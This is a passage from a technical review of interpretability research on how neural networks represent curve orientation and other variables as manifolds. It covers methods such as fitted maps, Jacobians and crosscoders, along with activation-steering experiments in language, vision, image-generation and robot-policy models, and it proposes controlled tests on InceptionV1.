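At the edge of a filled shape, the first harmonic of the conv2d0 loop mainly encodes which side is dark. The next layer largely discards that information, and in mixed3b the first harmonic encodes which way the curve bends. These two properties change together as a dark disc rotates past, so a sweep of dark discs would suggest that the first harmonic in conv2d0 leads to the one in mixed3b. Repeating the sweep with light discs on a dark background would separate the two properties, because the conv2d0 loop should shift by half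 a turn and the mixed3b loop should stay in place.

A second difficulty is that a single position in mixed3b covers a much larger part of the image than one in conv2d0, so it corresponds to a patch of positions in conv2d0. Pooling also keeps only the largest value in a small area, and the position of that value can change during the sweep.

### Fitting a map between the loops

One can also fit a matrix that predicts the later layer's vectors from the earlier layer's. Erdogan and Lucic do something similar within a single layer, relating an image's activations to those of its rotated copy. Between layers, a good fit may reveal little about the weights, because a sweep of 72 orientations gives fewer points than mixed3a has channels, so a matrix can usually match any target exactly. Testing the fitted matrix on arcs of other radii and colours would guard against this.

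Even with unlimited data, a fitted map can show that two layers contain similar information about orientation, but it can't establish how one computes it from the other. In the worked case, the best linear map explains 99.4% of the variance in the later loop, missing only the fourth and higher harmonics. It does so by mapping the early loop's second harmonic to the later loop's second harmonic, which the actual weights never do. A rotation with one overall scale factor, which is much more constrained, still explains 96%.

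### Following tangents with the Jacobian

The Jacobian J(θ) is the matrix of a layer's local slopes, which gives the change in every output for a small change in each input. For a layer with a ReLU, it equals the weight matrix with the rows of inactive units set to zero. If m₁(θ) and m₂(θ) are the loops in the two layers, the chain rule gives

m₂′(θ) = J(θ) m₁′(θ).

This always holds if m₁ contains all the inputs, so confirming it isn't evidence of anything. The method becomes useful when a researcher splits m₁′ into parts, such as the contributions of early curves and of lines, and applies J to each. In the worked case, the second harmonic's part gives exactly zero, which the fitted map didn't show. The tangent also shortens from 1.47 to 1.20 per radian, so neighbouring orientations end up 0.82 times as far apart.

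The result applies only near one input. A step of 5 degrees may switch a unit on or change which position supplies the maximum in a pooling layer, and the Jacobian then changes abruptly. The split also has to cover every branch that feeds the next layer. In mixed3b, the curve latents that Gorton found are mostly but not entirely in the 5×5 branch, so following them into mixed4a through that branch alone would miss part of their effect.

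*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a related method on three vision transformers. It trains a separate SAE on each layer and estimates one latent's effect on another by multiplying the slope between them by how far the first latent is from its median. Summing over image patches before computing the slopes made this about 200 times faster. Slopes in these models are noisy, and correcting for the noise let the resulting circuits explain 94% of the behaviour of a transformer trained with class labels, up from 74%.

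In one such circuit, colour contrast latents lead to a line latent, line latents to a curve latent, and lines and curves together to a more complex curve. The paper calls this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1, and the order of the stages does match. But the method sums effects over all patches, so it can't show whether the weights lie along a tangent or turn with orientation, which is the more specific part of the account in *Curve Circuits*. The paper also plots the tuning of second-layer curve latents, which together cover all angles, but it connects individual latents rather than following the loop they form from one layer to another.

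### Crosscoders across layers

A crosscoder learns one list of latents for several layers at once. Gorton's group crosscoders apply the idea to transformed images in a single layer. In a common version for layers, each latent *i* has one activation fᵢ and a separate direction dᵢₗ for each layer *l*:

- encoder: f = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗxₗ + c)
- decoder: x̂ₗ = bₗ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₗ

The lengths of a latent's directions show which layers contain the feature, without anyone having to name it in advance. The method assumes that the same activation is useful in every layer. In the worked case, a latent that fires weakly for opposite curves suits the early layer but not the later one, so the crosscoder has to compromise or learn separate latents. It could equally match the two loops through shared latents, but that would again show only that both layers contain the orientation, because training rewards accurate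 reconstruction and never uses the network's weights.

Crosscoders are easier to apply to transformers than to convolutional networks, because a transformer's layers usually have the same positions and vectors of the same length. For InceptionV1, one would have to align a 56×56 grid with a 28×28 grid and decide which early positions belong to each later one. Tiling is also a problem, because a crosscoder can divide a loop among many latents, as an SAE does.

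### A prediction about curvature and position

Fel and colleagues predict that in deeper layers of InceptionV1 the curve manifold turns into a code similar to the one in V4, an area of the brain's visual cortex. Neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of a boundary together with its position on the object, for example a sharp bend at the upper right. Fel and colleagues say that the same kind of dictionary should find this code in InceptionV1, but they report no test.

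The prediction is based on the comparison with the brain. A dictionary of subspaces can detect such a code if it exists but gives no reason to expect one. The circuits of InceptionV1 offer some indirect support, because they contain units that depend on a curve's orientation and position together. Circle detectors respond to curves that bend around a centre, and the units that Olah and colleagues call evolutes respond to curves that face away from it.

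A test could use closed outlines with a single bump, varying the curvature κ of the bump and its angle ψ around the outline. If a block represents the two properties separately, its contribution is a sum p(κ) + q(ψ), and for any two curvatures and two angles

m(κ₁, ψ₁) − m(κ₁, ψ₂) − m(κ₂, ψ₁) + m(κ₂, ψ₂) = 0.

A joint code would give a nonzero value. ReLUs and pooling would cause some interaction even with random weights, so the size of the effect would have to be compared with its size in an untrained copy and in mixed3b.

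## Interventions: does the network use the manifold?

A loop in a layer's activations shows that the layer contains information about orientation, but later layers may not use it. They respond only to some directions in activation space, and a shift in any other direction leaves the output unchanged. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the geometry of a model's representations and the geometry of its outputs "need not align at all".

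### What an intervention has to show

Researchers test whether later layers use a manifold by changing an activation vector partway through the network and letting the remaining layers compute the output. If they do, moving the vector from the point for 40 degrees to the point for 70 should make the network respond as if the curve in the image had turned by 30 degrees.

Such a result needs two controls. A straight-line control moves the vector directly between the same endpoints instead of along the manifold, to test whether the shape of the path matters. A random control makes an equally large change in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, because a large enough push in almost any direction can change the output.

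For a move from θ₀ to θ₁, with *t* going from 0 to 1, the two paths are

- along the manifold: m((1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁)
- in a straight line: (1 − t)m(θ₀) + t·m(θ₁)

An intervention can move an activation from 0 to 180 degrees on the simplified InceptionV1 curve with three harmonics either along the curve or in a straight line. Halfway along the curve, the activation is at the point for 90 degrees. Halfway along the straight line, it is 0.84 away from the curve, and the nearest points on the curve are still those for 0 and 180 degrees. If later layers use the manifold, the output should turn gradually along the curve and jump or become incoherent along the straight line. Short moves can't distinguish the paths well, because between 0 and 20 degrees the middle of the straight line is only about 0.05 from the curve.

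Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the fullest version of this comparison, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve and 50 along a straight line. Probability passed from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line.

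They scored the paths by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measuring how far the steered outputs were from it. The distance between a steered output *p* and an output *q* on that curve is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). For weekdays, the total distance to the nearest outputs on the curve was 0.34 when steering along the manifold and 0.93 when steering along the straight line. For people's ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Over four tasks, steering along straight lines put the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the curve as steering along the manifold.

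They also worked backwards from the outputs with a procedure they call pullback. It searches for activations that make the outputs follow their usual curve, without aiming for the curve in activation space. The paths it found resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is stronger evidence than the forward test, because the search could have found a path of another shape.

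### Moving a car along a fitted curve

Goodfire introduced a visual version of the test in May 2026, using the small model that predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. As Wurgaft and colleagues describe it, an encoder converts each image into 64 numbers. A recurrent network combines these with the chosen action (push left, push right or do nothing). A decoder then produces the change from the current frame to the next.

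The researchers recorded the encoder's vectors during 100 runs, grouped them by the car's position and fitted a smooth curve through the group averages. They then moved the vector from position −0.4 to position 0.4 (the scale runs from −1.2 to 0.6) in 20 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car became blurred or its position looked ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end.

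The jumps occur because the curve folds back on itself, so a straight line between the vectors for two positions can pass close to the vector for a third, and the car then appears at that third position. The vectors for the left wall and near the goal are close together even though the positions are far apart in the valley.

Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06. These figures don't test whether the decoder uses the curve. The car model outputs an image, not probabilities, so they calculated the probability of each position *b* from the encoder's vector *v* and the average vector μ_b for that position:

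p_b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5).

This formula doesn't use the recurrent network or the decoder, so the correlation could be just as high even if neither used position. The pullback test for the car has the same problem, because it uses these probabilities as its target.

Only the decoded frames show what the later layers do with the edited vector. The main example covers one pair of positions and has no score. Comparing the car's position in each decoded frame with the intended position would give a score.

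Goodfire's interactive demo is weaker evidence than the frames in the paper because, according to its caption, it blends the images of the 20 nearest known states. A blurred frame therefore shows that the path is far from those states, but not what the decoder would have produced. The demo adds a useful comparison with a path along the direction of a linear probe trained to read the car's position.

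### Steering within blocks of SDXL

SDXL is an image generator that turns noise into a picture in repeated steps, guided by a text prompt. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on its activations, looked for blocks that represented recognizable things, and found one for pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a pretzel and ran four steps of generation while holding the block at a value chosen from those it had taken in real activations. Values from different parts of the block gave different-looking pretzels.

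For blocks representing hats, men and coffee, they explored the activations more systematically with a Kohonen map, a grid that bends to follow a cloud of points. During fitting, each point pulls the nearest grid node and its neighbours on the grid towards itself, so adjacent nodes end up close together in the cloud. They set the block to each node's value in turn and generated an image. Images from the same region of the grid looked alike, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

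Fel and colleagues argue that moving through the dense parts of a block keeps the images relevant, whereas moving in an arbitrary direction could degrade them. They present example images but no scores, and they did not compare these edits with edits along straight lines or within random subspaces.

Without those comparisons, other explanations remain possible. Small changes to a generator's activations usually cause small changes in the image, so neighbouring nodes could give similar images in a random subspace too. The prompt already specifies a hat, which may be enough to keep one in the picture. Nobody had specified beforehand what each position in the hat block should look like, so there was also no prediction to test.

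A better test would fix the prompt and the starting noise, then compare a move within the hat block with an equally large random change. If the block represents hats, moves within it should alter the hat much more than the background.

### Seven variables in a robot policy

A robot's commands are easier to score than pictures because they are already numbers. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026) examined MolmoBot, a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. MolmoBot has two parts. The vision-language model reads the images and instructions, and the action expert receives the robot's joint angles, reads from the vision-language model at every layer and generates a short sequence of movements.

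The researchers studied seven variables in a simulator:

| Variable | Part of the model | Shape | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper's location | vision-language | nearly undistorted 3D space | arm |
| Target's location | vision-language | nearly undistorted 3D space | object |
| Distance to target | vision-language | two nearly perpendicular directions | object |
| Contact with target | vision-language | one direction | object |
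| Phase of the task | action expert | four clusters | camera frames |
| Wrist angle | action expert | open arc | wrist, then activations |
| Gripper opening | action expert | two clusters, mostly along one axis | activations |

One of the two directions for distance represents distances under 15 centimetres, and the other represents longer ones. When the researchers erased 32 directions that carried the longer distances, a linear probe's R² for those distances fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while its R² for short distances stayed at 0.71. This shows that the two ranges are encoded separately. But the researchers erased the directions from recorded activations and didn't run the robot without them, so the test doesn't show that the robot uses either encoding.

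The MolmoBot policy normally receives the current frame and one from eight steps earlier. To test the role of the task's phase, they showed it the current frame twice, as if the arm had stopped. This raised the share of commands to close the gripper by 43 percentage points while the arm was reaching for an object and lowered it by 68 points while the arm was placing one. The decoded phase also shifted towards grasping during the reach. The policy evidently uses motion to decide when to move the gripper, but the frames could influence those commands without going through the phase clusters.

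### Editing the wrist and the gripper

Activations were edited to change behaviour for only two of the seven variables. The wrist angle forms an arc in activation space, rather than a circle like the orientation of a drawn curve. The joint stops at 172.8 degrees in either direction, and the action expert receives its angle as a plain number that doesn't wrap around. The ends of the arc are far apart, although the wrist positions they represent differ by only about 14 degrees.

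The researchers trained a small autoencoder that represents wrist rotation on a circle, so that they could move along this arc. They rotated a point on the circle, decoded it and added the resulting difference to the action expert's activations. If the edit worked as a command, it would turn the wrist in the chosen direction, but if it changed the policy's estimate of the current angle, the wrist should turn the opposite way, because the policy would correct an error that isn't there.

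The wrist turned in the opposite direction to the edit. With single edits of 20 or 40 degrees in either direction, the decoded movement was 0.33 degrees against the edit for each degree added. When the researchers repeated the edit at every decision, the wrist rotated backwards by 1.0 to 1.3 times the added angle. A simple model of the correction predicts close to this amount. If the policy's target angle is G but it overestimates the wrist's angle by 20 degrees, it will stop correcting when the real angle is G − 20.

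This is the most informative of the vision-based tests because both the direction and the size of the response fit a specific role for the representation. General disruption would probably not reverse the movement whenever the edit changed sign. The tests used scenes that the autoencoder had not seen in training, but only a handful.

The evidence that the arc's shape matters is weaker, because the study didn't test straight-line or random edits as controls for the wrist. On a flat circle, moving along the tangent would miss the intended point by only 6% of the radius after 20 degrees and 24% after 40. A fixed vector might therefore have worked almost as well as following the arc, particularly for smaller edits.

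For the gripper, the researchers used pullback to find activation changes that reversed the open or close command without changing the arm commands. In layer 32, these changes pointed from one natural cluster towards the other, and about 70% of their variance lay along one direction. Moving along this direction alone reversed the gripper command but also changed the arm commands, so changing only the gripper command required more dimensions. These results are for computed commands, which the robot did not carry out.

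Edits earlier in the action expert, in layer 9, could also reverse the gripper command, but they did not point from one cluster towards the other, so the visible geometry was a poor guide to which edits worked. In the vision-language model, a probe could still read the gripper command in the later layers, but by layer 28 optimized edits reversed the command no more often than a control edit. Each layer of the action expert reads the vision-language model's layer at the same depth, so an edit that late can affect only the action expert's last few layers.

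The researchers repeated the gripper edits in two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, using recordings from real robots. One direction reversed the command in 94% to 96% of attempts, again with extra arm movement. They did not repeat the wrist edits, so the finding that an edit can act on the policy's estimate of its own state comes from one model in simulation.

### What "on the manifold" means

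The tests vary in their controls as well as in what they measured:

| Test | Straight-line control | Random control | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | yes | none in the main results | distance from usual outputs |
| Car position | yes | none in the main results | example frames |
| SDXL blocks | no | no | example images |
| Robot wrist | no | no | degrees of rotation |
| Robot gripper | no | control edit in the vision-language model | share of commands reversed |

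In the tests with a straight-line control, staying "on the manifold" means following a curve the researchers fitted to recorded activations. In the blog post *Single Token Geometry 04*, which promotes a rival theory, deepmanifold calls this use of the word "too operational and under-defined". The objection has a practical basis, because for weekdays the data provide only seven averages, and the fitting method determines the curve between them.

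The test also guarantees part of the orderly output. If each day's average activation makes the model answer with that day, then a path that visits the averages in calendar order has to produce the days in that order. A path of short straight segments between the same averages would be a useful control. If it worked as well as the smooth curve, the results would support staying near activations the model normally produces, but not following that particular curve between the averages.

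Researchers can also test the curve by leaving some values out of the fit. For the car, they could fit the curve without any positions between −0.1 and 0.1, then move the vector through the gap. If the decoder drew the car at the missing positions, the curve would have correctly predicted the model's behavior outside the data used to fit it.

### The curve manifold of InceptionV1

None of the InceptionV1 studies by Cammarata and colleagues, Gorton, or Fel and colleagues reports moving an activation along the curve manifold and measuring the effect on later layers. Fel and colleagues call the analysis that precedes their work on SDXL, including that of the curve block, "purely statistical". The closest experiment replaced the curve neurons with hand-written ones, which tests whether the replacements do the same job but not whether later layers use an activation's position on a loop.

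The test itself would be fairly simple. Replacing a photograph's whole activation vector with an average for another orientation would also erase colour and texture, so the edit should change only the curve's contribution:

x′ = x − m(40°) + m(100°).

A random control would make a change of the same length in a random six-dimensional subspace. The straight-line control would use points on the line between m(40°) and m(100°). For the simplified curve, the midpoint of this line is 0.42 from the point for 70 degrees. Edits should also not make any channel negative, because mixed3b's activations come after a ReLU and no image could produce negative values.

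The experiment would measure the units in mixed4a that combine curves, such as the large circle detectors. Turning one curve out of line with the circle should reduce a detector's response, and turning a misplaced curve into line should increase it. We can use the weights from mixed3b to predict which units should change and by how much, so this experiment, unlike the SDXL examples, could prove the prediction wrong.
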